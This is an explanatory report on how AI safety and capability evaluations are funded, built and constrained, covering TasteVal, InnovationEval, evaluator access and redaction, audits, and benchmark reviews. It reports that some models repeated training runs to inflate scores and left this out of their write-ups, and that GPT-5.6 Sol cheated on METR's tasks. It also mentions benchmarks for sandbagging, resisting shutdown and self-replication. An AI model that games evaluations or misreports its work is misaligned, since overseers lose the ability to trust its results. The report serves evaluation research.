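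Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. But Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final solutions, regardless of how quickly the models found them. By that measure there was no clear acceleration, and the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout. Opus 5.5's improvement over a simple starting solution was only 14% larger than the experts'.

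The same runs can therefore support a claim of sudden acceleration or one of steady progress. Jaffe and Sherburn give both results in their abstract, but people who want attention have an obvious reason to repeat only the acceleration. For a threshold on automated AI research, the better measure depends on the threat model. If computing power limits research, reaching the same result in half the time matters a great deal. If progress depends on new ideas, the final solutions are more informative. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature.

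The tasks are also tidier than real research, because the Researcher can see a reliable score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. But they did little to optimise the software around the models, so the scores may understate what a developer could achieve.

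TasteVal gives unusually good information about its costs. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary. The 24 human runs therefore cost about $219,000. At Opus 5.5's rate, running a model six times on each of the eight tasks costs about $13,500, so the human runs cost about as much as testing 16 models. Designing and building the tasks took about 240 hours in total.

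The grantmaker Coefficient Giving funded the work. Until November 2025 it was called Open Philanthropy, as InfluenceWatch notes.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives a model more freedom by asking it to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each to develop a new way of improving a language model after its first, general stage of training. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

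On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them, so an automatic grader that accepted the reported scores would have overestimated both models.

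The computing was fairly cheap. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use, 3,000 hours would cost $7,500. Checking the work is a bigger problem because it takes experts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test, in which AI agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The team then spent more than 100 hours reading the logs to find out what had gone wrong.

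InnovationEval is also difficult to repeat. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, and both appeared to have memorised details of SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Its score still shows how well it can carry out a known idea, but not whether it could have come up with the idea itself. To test the next model's inventiveness, Epoch AI needs another paper that the model hasn't seen, and a higher score might only mean that the new discovery was easier. Because the test uses only one paper, nobody can tell how much SDPO's difficulty affected the result.

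### How the costs compare

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is an automated question set that tests part of the same ability. It gives a model 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and records how often the model prefers the same one as experienced researchers. Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement between humans was 77%. TASTE is much easier to run than TasteVal, but it compares a model with expert opinion, not with the outcome of an experiment. With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing.

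Fable 5 looked worse than human researchers on these questions. The slightly newer Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.72 on TasteVal, although its interval included 1. The two tests cover different parts of research judgement, so both results could be right. But a company that ran only the questions might conclude that its models were further behind people than they are.

In the table, the wage figure for the laboratory trial assumes $20 an hour.

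| Design | Main costs | Time | Repeating it for a new model | Ease of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Writing questions and recruiting people for a baseline | Usually hours | Same questions, until they leak or saturate | Easy for any company to add to its release tests |
| Laboratory trial | About $450,000 in wages, plus laboratory and staff | Eight weeks of sessions and months of analysis | New participants each time | Very hard to fit in before a release |
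| Simulated network | Expert time to build the network | About 20 hours for a human expert | Same network, until models beat it | Fairly easy for a tester with the right equipment |
| TasteVal | About $219,000 for human experts, then about $13,500 per model | Up to five days per run | Same tasks and same Coder | Depends on its makers, who keep the tasks private |
| InnovationEval | About $7,500 of computing per model, plus expert checking | Long runs and manual review | A new paper that the model has not seen | Hard without specialist staff |

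The total cost of testing N models is roughly C = F + Nm, where F is the cost of building the test and m is the cost of running it on one model. For TasteVal, F is about $250,000 if the authors' time is valued at the experts' rate, and m is about $13,500. Testing 20 models would therefore cost about $26,000 per model. In a laboratory trial, most of the cost is in m, because people who have learned the tasks can't take part again as novices. Twenty trials of the 2025 size would cost about $9 million in wages alone. A single grant can therefore pay for a good trial, but there may be no money to repeat it when the models improve.

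Test builders can sometimes avoid paying for a human baseline. METR compared AI agents with volunteers on a public project who compete to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the volunteers had already made 82 improvements, so METR only had to estimate what that work would have cost. The result was about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and METR let the agents spend up to $10,000 per run. The estimate is very uncertain because it relied on interviews with two contributors and AI-generated guesses about the effort involved.

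Automatic grading can also make an expensive design cheaper. In OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, models try to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. Experts need dozens of hours to grade each attempt. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to write more than 8,300 specific checks and had an AI model apply them. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that this cut the cost from thousands of dollars per paper to $66, with 83% accuracy compared with human graders. That accuracy is good enough to follow a trend, but the AI grader could give the wrong answer for a model close to a threshold.

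But automation doesn't guarantee a repeatable result. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that when METR ran its established software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated often. Its estimated time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number reliable. Although the tasks were old and the scoring was automatic, someone still had to read what the model had done and decide what to count.

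### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy tried to pay for better tests directly through a call for proposals that was open until at least April 2025. It expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, each lasting six months to two years. The smallest grant would not quite have covered the cost of TasteVal's experts, but the largest could probably have paid for a laboratory trial with several hundred people.

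The funder argued that existing tests of dangerous abilities were inadequate, and required new benchmarks to be relevant to a global catastrophe. It was most interested in AI research, cyberattacks, mastery of unfamiliar adversarial environments, and abilities that could undermine human oversight. It also required construct validity for both low and high scores, and wanted tests that could confirm a danger as well as rule one out.

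Several of these demands work against leaderboard incentives. The call favored tests of a specific dangerous skill over tests of general programming, and tests of the hardest necessary steps over both. It asked applicants to compare models with professionals and novices where the threat model requires it, which is expensive and doesn't improve a model's ranking. It also offered money for research that companies have little reason to advertise, on elicitation and on whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones.

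The call asks for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer, partly so that the benchmark won't saturate. Such hard tasks make sense for testing whether an AI can do an elite hacker's job. But a novice can be dangerous with much less skill, so a test of that risk doesn't need them. The benchmark part of the call also covered only AI agents, so a trial of how much AI helps human beginners would have been a poor fit.

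The funder also wanted a specific threat model for any ability outside its list, showing that a catastrophe would require that ability. This keeps out vague proposals but favours risks that experts have already studied. Someone who suspects a new danger may need to run a rough test first to find out whether a threat model is worth writing.

The funder also treated adoption as a sign of success, noting that several benchmarks from its earlier call, in November 2023, had already been used to test models before release. Its examples were LAB-Bench (a set of biology questions), Cybench and METR's tasks, which the British and American government institutes had run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

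Yet the same call criticises two of these tests. It says that Cybench measures only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, and that a model had already matched humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Testers had adopted both because they were available and useful, even though neither could show that a model was dangerous.

Funders have good reason to want adoption, because a test that nobody runs can't affect a decision. But counting adoptions gives applicants a reason to build tests that fit easily into an existing release process, with automatic grading and a short running time. The call encourages this by giving extra credit for compatibility with widely used testing software. A better criterion would be whether a result had changed anyone's decision. However, the adopters in the funder's examples were government testers, who have less reason than companies to avoid a test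 that might give an alarming result.

The call also mentions two other ways of paying for tests, both closed by then. METR had offered bounties for individual tasks, and the AI Security Institute had asked outsiders for evaluations of extreme risks. Bounties suit tasks that a builder can finish alone and METR can easily check, so they are a good way to add to an existing collection. They would be a poor way to pay for a laboratory trial, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars before anyone has a result. A prize paid only to the winners has the same drawback, because most teams can't afford to run a trial they might not be paid for.

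### Publication credit

For academics, credit can matter as much as money. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 critical publications on benchmarks from 2014 to 2024. Several describe dataset work as low-status in machine learning, where researchers get more recognition for building models. Others argue that thorough evaluation competes with publishing new models, and that publication depends too heavily on high scores.

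The review is good evidence that many researchers see a problem, but it can't show how common the problem is. Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known critical paper and followed its references and citations. They looked for papers mainly about the faults of benchmarks and left out papers that only introduced a new one. A researcher who had built an unusual test and been well credited for it would probably not appear in the review.

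One study in the review found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other areas of research. Another compared medical benchmarks with what doctors said they needed, and found none for the tasks they most urgently wanted AI to do. A third found that only four of 24 language model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results. These findings fit the idea that researchers get too little credit for careful new tests, but a shortage of money or data could also explain them.

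Researchers also seem to get credit for new benchmarks. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has had a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks since 2021. A review by Eriksson and colleagues cites a survey in which about 46% of the AI safety benchmarks dated from 2023 alone, and 15 more benchmarks appeared in the first two months of 2024. But the review also found that most benchmarks use text, and that safety tests are almost always in English. Publication incentives may therefore encourage new benchmarks in familiar formats without encouraging new kinds of test.

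Time is a plausible reason for this. A small team can write a few hundred questions, run ten models and submit a paper within months. The laboratory trial needed a fully equipped laboratory, ethical approval and eight weeks of daily sessions, and its main result was that the two groups barely differed. Researchers also cite a benchmark each time they use it, while few people can repeat a laboratory trial. None of the studies in the review measured how much these differences affect what safety researchers choose to build.

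### When funders offset leaderboard incentives

Grants do most to offset these incentives when they pay for things that a ranking doesn't need. A leaderboard can rank 20 models without comparing any of them with a person, so Coefficient Giving's funding for TasteVal's experts was valuable. So are grants for human participants, manual review of what a model did, and repeating a good study on newer models. Funders also have to accept that the result may be dull or inconclusive, as it was in the laboratory trial.

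Funders reinforce leaderboard incentives when they judge a test by how many organisations use it. Suppose a funder has $3 million. It could pay for ten question sets at $300,000 each, with each set adopted by five organisations, or for one large trial that no company would run itself. The question sets would have 50 adoptions and the trial would have none, even if only the trial could show whether a model helps novices make a virus.

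Even a well-designed grant can produce a test that developers later compete on. TasteVal's results include a table that ranks models by a single number, which measures a skill that AI companies badly want. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the companies may not yet be training for it directly. If they start to, the grant will have given developers a new target as well as helping to measure a danger. That risk is much smaller for a test of whether beginners can grow a virus, because few customers would pay for a model that does well on it. For the same reason, such a test is unlikely to exist unless a government or a charity pays for it.

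## How outside evaluators depend on the companies they test

A government or a charity can pay for a test for dangerous capabilities, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model to test. Outside evaluators therefore have to accept the developer's terms on access, time, usage and often publication. These terms mostly hinder tests that are slow or unfamiliar.

### Short deadlines and capped access

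In July 2026 some evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers. The developer capped how much they could use it, so they couldn't finish large evaluations in time. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thought these problems arose because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

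Company reports support this account. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and no more time than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose an evaluator has five days of round-the-clock access and the developer allows four runs at a time. The evaluator can then run a 20-hour hacking exercise at most 24 times, which is enough for three attempts at each of eight exercises. If the model can complete one of them a tenth of the time, there is a 73% chance that all three attempts will fail and the evaluator will miss this ability. With 28 days, the evaluator could make 16 attempts at each exercise, and the chance would fall to 19%. These limits barely affect written questions, since the model could answer 28,800 of them in five days at a minute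 each.

An evaluator with little time will sensibly choose short questions with automatic grading, or reuse a test that already works. Charnock and colleagues observe that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design a new method, adapt an old one, build software around the model or rerun a test that failed. An uplift study takes even longer. The laboratory trial with novices needed eight weeks of sessions.

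Companies can also help with costs. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. This help matters most for long tests, which use many tokens and are hardest to run on a small budget.

### Control over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them editorial independence days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

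Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

Editing can change a report without changing its findings. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on its AI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. The researchers maintained that the main conclusions had stayed the same.

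An evaluator's need for future access can influence both what it publishes and which tests it designs. Let B be the value of publishing a damaging result, A the value of future access, and r the extra risk of losing that access. An evaluator that weighs only these things will publish when

B > rA

If future access to a company's models is worth 100 units to an evaluator, and publishing a result adds a 10% risk of losing that access, the result has to be worth more than 10 units to justify publishing it. An evaluator that expects this tradeoff may avoid tests likely to embarrass the company. Donations don't remove the problem, because donors can't provide unreleased models. This applies even to METR, whose *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026.

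METR's experience suggests that an evaluator can sometimes criticize a company publicly with little risk of losing access. In May 2026 METR publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. But METR is well known, and Anthropic would have attracted criticism by dropping it. A small firm hoping for its first agreement has more reason to fear that a company would turn it away for publishing similar criticism.

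Anthropic's new system also gives newcomers less freedom. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but they can object publicly. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much more access. Extending access gradually is reasonable for security, but someone with an unfamiliar kind of test is likely to start in the lowest tier, where the scope is narrowest.

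### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that companies and evaluators can state exactly what an evaluator received. Each level covers access to the model, time, and information about the model.

At AL1, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers and written reasoning, but they can't see its internal calculations. This is called black-box access. They can also use versions of the model that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters around it. At AL2, they can also train the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. At AL3, they also get full access to the model's internal calculations, more freedom in how they train it, and full reports of the company's own tests.

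The limits in the last column of the table are inferences from these conditions.

| Level | Danger tests it permits | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question sets, hacking exercises and other tasks, without refusals lowering the score | Finding abilities that appear only after further training |
| AL2 | Tests of a version trained for the dangerous task, and more precise scores from fewer attempts | Finding abilities that the model hides even after training |
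| AL3 | Searches inside the model for hidden abilities or signs of sandbagging | Showing whether a person could use the model's help in the real world |

Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can save evaluators a lot of time. Suppose a model chooses the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 320 attempts to estimate this rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. One who sees the probabilities can read off the 30% after a single attempt. This works for short answers, but it wouldn't replace repeated runs of a 20-hour hacking exercise.

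Training access matters more for ruling out danger because it would let outsiders build the specially trained versions that Adler wanted companies to test, without waiting for the companies. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible. They think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards could handle any that remain. They found no case of outside evaluators trying AL3's deepest access on a closed model.

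Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about how much time evaluators need. They give AL1 evaluators at least 20 business days and say these evaluators have too little time to design their own tests, but elsewhere they treat 20 days as enough. The levels are more useful for describing access to the model than for deciding how long an evaluation should take.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a company's funding of an outside benchmark concerns FrontierMath, a set of original math problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The problems can take specialists hours or days, and a computer can check the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after that announcement.

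OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI explained that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI would hold some back for independent checks. Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50.

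There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that the earlier result was dishonest, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But until Epoch AI could test models on problems with withheld solutions, outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise.

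The same arrangement would cause a different problem in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a company with the questions could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving the wider ability intact. FrontierMath also had features a company would want in a benchmark it pays for. It measured an ability that helps sell models, left plenty of room for higher scores, and could be graded by computer.

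### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better conditions when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

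Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the information Anthropic gave it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, internal surveys and documents on AI's contributions to research. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic also withheld information in a few cases.

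METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

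According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help competitors move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer explanation from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

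The safety argument for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to any rival. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which ones were needed for safety. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concedes the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

METR had combined many sources to study a question outside the scope of any standard benchmark, but after the redactions, the main figure it could publish came from Anthropic's version of an index that merges benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4, possibly because Anthropic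 tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real progress.

Even so, METR's access revealed something that public testing could not. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup below a factor of 2, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

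How much companies redact seems to depend heavily on the subject. Earlier in 2026, METR spent a month assessing whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Studies of automated AI research are more vulnerable to redaction, because the evidence of danger often also describes how the company stays ahead of its competitors.

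### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to check companies' safety claims against confidential evidence, and proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The highest, which is not yet feasible, would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they had audited. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

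Companies could publish a redacted report while giving the full version to their boards and sometimes to regulators. This would be a good way to settle the dispute over METR's report, because a regulator could judge whether each redaction was necessary without showing the evidence to rivals. Zvi supports a more forceful version: a congressional subpoena to Anthropic for the full report.

A shortage of qualified people is a serious obstacle. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to government examiners working inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams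 of examiners, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. They could investigate one question well, as METR did, but they couldn't vouch for everything else.

Companies also fear leaks. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would spread a small workforce even more thinly and make it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

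Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose each auditor and pay a fixed fee. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar system with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work with repeat measurements. Under this system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

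This result is encouraging, but the experiment changed several things at once, so the payment method may not fully explain it. Inspectors could also measure a factory's emissions again with standard equipment, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed instrument for most dangerous capabilities. A common fund would remove only the auditor's dependence on the company's fees. If the company still decided how much access to give, the auditor would still have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

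### European and American commitments

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code as requiring at least AL1. In the earlier example, giving evaluators four weeks instead of five days made them far more likely to notice a rare success.

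The code doesn't define appropriate access precisely. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, and it describes best practice partly by what model providers already accept, so the minimum may stay low if every company gives shallow access. Developers can object that a month of testing delays a release, and that the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the final version. Evaluators could reduce the second problem by starting on earlier versions and repeating their most important tests on the final one.

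The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. RBC-Ukraine notes that the agreement doesn't explain how the reviews should work. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access and protection for auditors against retaliation.

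A deadline makes it harder for companies to postpone audits indefinitely. But minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies will have to hire auditors before those standards exist. If each company chooses its own auditor, it can also favour one that asks for less access. The short notice gives an advantage to audit firms that already have staff and procedures in place, which help more with checking security records than with inventing a test for a new risk.

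### Whether audit standards would favour familiar tests

Fixed standards that listed the tests a company had to run would probably favour familiar ones. Auditors need procedures they can repeat and defend, and a company wants to know in advance what it has to do. An established hacking benchmark meets both needs better than an experimental study with uncertain results. Once a test was on the list, developers would have a reason to prepare for it, and evaluators could get steady work updating it.

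Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. They want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope when new problems appear. But they want automated and reproducible procedures wherever feasible. These are much easier to write for question sets than for laboratory trials or investigations of a company's research.

A standard could instead specify the conditions of an audit, such as training access, a minimum number of days and the right to disclose redactions. Evaluators could then use whichever test suited the risk. But results would be harder to compare, and a weak auditor could satisfy the standard with an easy test. A small set of required tests would limit these problems, provided it left enough time for other tests. If the required tests took 15 of an auditor's 20 days, the remaining five would rarely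 be enough to build a new one.

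## What existing safety tests cover and leave out

An auditor with only five days will use a test that already exists, so a risk without a test is likely to go unexamined. Several reviews have sorted public safety tests by the risks they cover and found that most cover familiar risks in simple formats. Incentives may explain this pattern, but familiar risks may also be easier to test.

### The review of 210 benchmarks

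*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these reviews. The team searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "alignment", "bias", "privacy" or "adversarial", and checked by hand that each paper introduced a safety benchmark. They then classified the benchmarks in batches, found no new patterns after 160, and stopped at 210. A second author checked each classification, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

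They sorted the risks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid from risk management. It classifies each risk by whether people are aware of it and whether they understand it, meaning that they have evidence of how the failure happens.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and documented | 170 | 81% | ToxiGen, which measures hateful text with established prompts |
| Anticipated but poorly understood | 33 | 16% | GPTFuzz, which generates new prompts for getting around a model's safeguards |
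| Documented in other fields but seldom tested for in AI safety | 5 | 2% | CARNOVEL, which puts self-driving software in unfamiliar conditions |
| Unforeseen | 2 | 1% | LLMArena, in which several AI agents interact and may behave in unplanned ways |

The benchmarks are as similar in format as they are in subject. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, 186 use a fixed set of data, and 143 test a model in a single exchange. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. Seventy-two clearly state which risks they leave out.

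A pass rate says little about risk unless one also knows how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

On one benchmark, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 80.6% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual requests were about 42 times as common as hateful ones. Together, these figures imply that users would get a sexual answer about 170 times as often as a hateful one, although the refusal rates were less than 15 percentage points apart.

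This works for common harms but would be misleading for a biological attack, because very few people ask for help with one and a single success could be catastrophic. Yu and colleagues therefore also multiply by the severity of the harm. They demonstrate this with copyright claims, for which court awards provide real figures, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks.

The counts are imprecise, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat them as indicative. Ending a search for benchmarks when no new patterns appear works well for listing their flaws, but not for estimating how common a rare kind of benchmark is. Even if the 210 benchmarks were a random sample, finding two that test for unforeseen risks would be compatible with a true share of about 0.3% to 3.4%.

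The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both measure whether attackers can get a model to comply with harmful requests, but Yu and colleagues classify HarmBench under poorly understood risks and JailbreakBench under known ones. HarmBench uses fixed data, while they say JailbreakBench does not.

### Other samples of safety tests

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. The best-known ones mostly cover risks that researchers have long studied, while newer or more specialised ones cover several risks that matter more once a model is in use. Of the 195, 165 are only in English. Benchmarks also use the same label for different measurements. For example, a "safety score" records whether a model withholds forbidden information in one benchmark, and is a weighted measure of medical safety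 in another. Solanke concludes that the field has plenty of tests but no shared way of measuring.

The gaps look much worse in *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which compares benchmark questions with the European Union's code of practice. The code dates from July 2025 and names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation (*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). Prandi and colleagues checked an AI model's judgement against 597 human-labelled questions, then had it sort 194,955 questions by the abilities and tendencies that the code lists. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI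 on its own.

This result depends heavily on the sample. The questions came from six benchmarks, and 89% of the questions came from just two, MMLU (general knowledge) and BBQ (social bias). Unsurprisingly, general knowledge questions don't test self-replication. Prandi and colleagues chose mostly from benchmarks that appeared in large developers' reports. Their list of those benchmarks showed that OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, but the final six included none of these. The study does show that a company couldn't satisfy the code by reporting its usual scores, which was the paper's main point.

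Specialised tests for these risks do exist. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 for AI systems that can use tools or act in an environment. Six are mainly about autonomy and control. One of these, RepliBench, has 86 tasks on skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining its own weights and finding computers to run on. Another tests whether models resist being shut down. None of the six is among the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues.

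Li and colleagues also found nine benchmarks on risks from several agents interacting and seven on agents' memory, but none mainly about robustness, such as whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rephrases a request. Only five of the 40 benchmarks ran in realistic containers or on live systems. Twenty-four measured safety without checking whether the agent remained useful, so an agent that refused everything could do well on many of them.

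By September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), had found public benchmarks for all four of the code's risks. They chose 19 that they thought gave the clearest evidence and tested 18 models on 1,188 of their questions. They rewrote each question in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst answer to each question. So even a test of a known risk can miss a lot if it presents each request in only one form.

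| Review | Sample | How the sample was chosen | Finding on coverage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | Keyword search, then reading until no new patterns appeared | 81% cover known risks | Few tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Solanke | 195 safety benchmarks | A catalogue covering 2018 to 2026 | The best-known tests cover long-studied risks | Mixes very different kinds of test |
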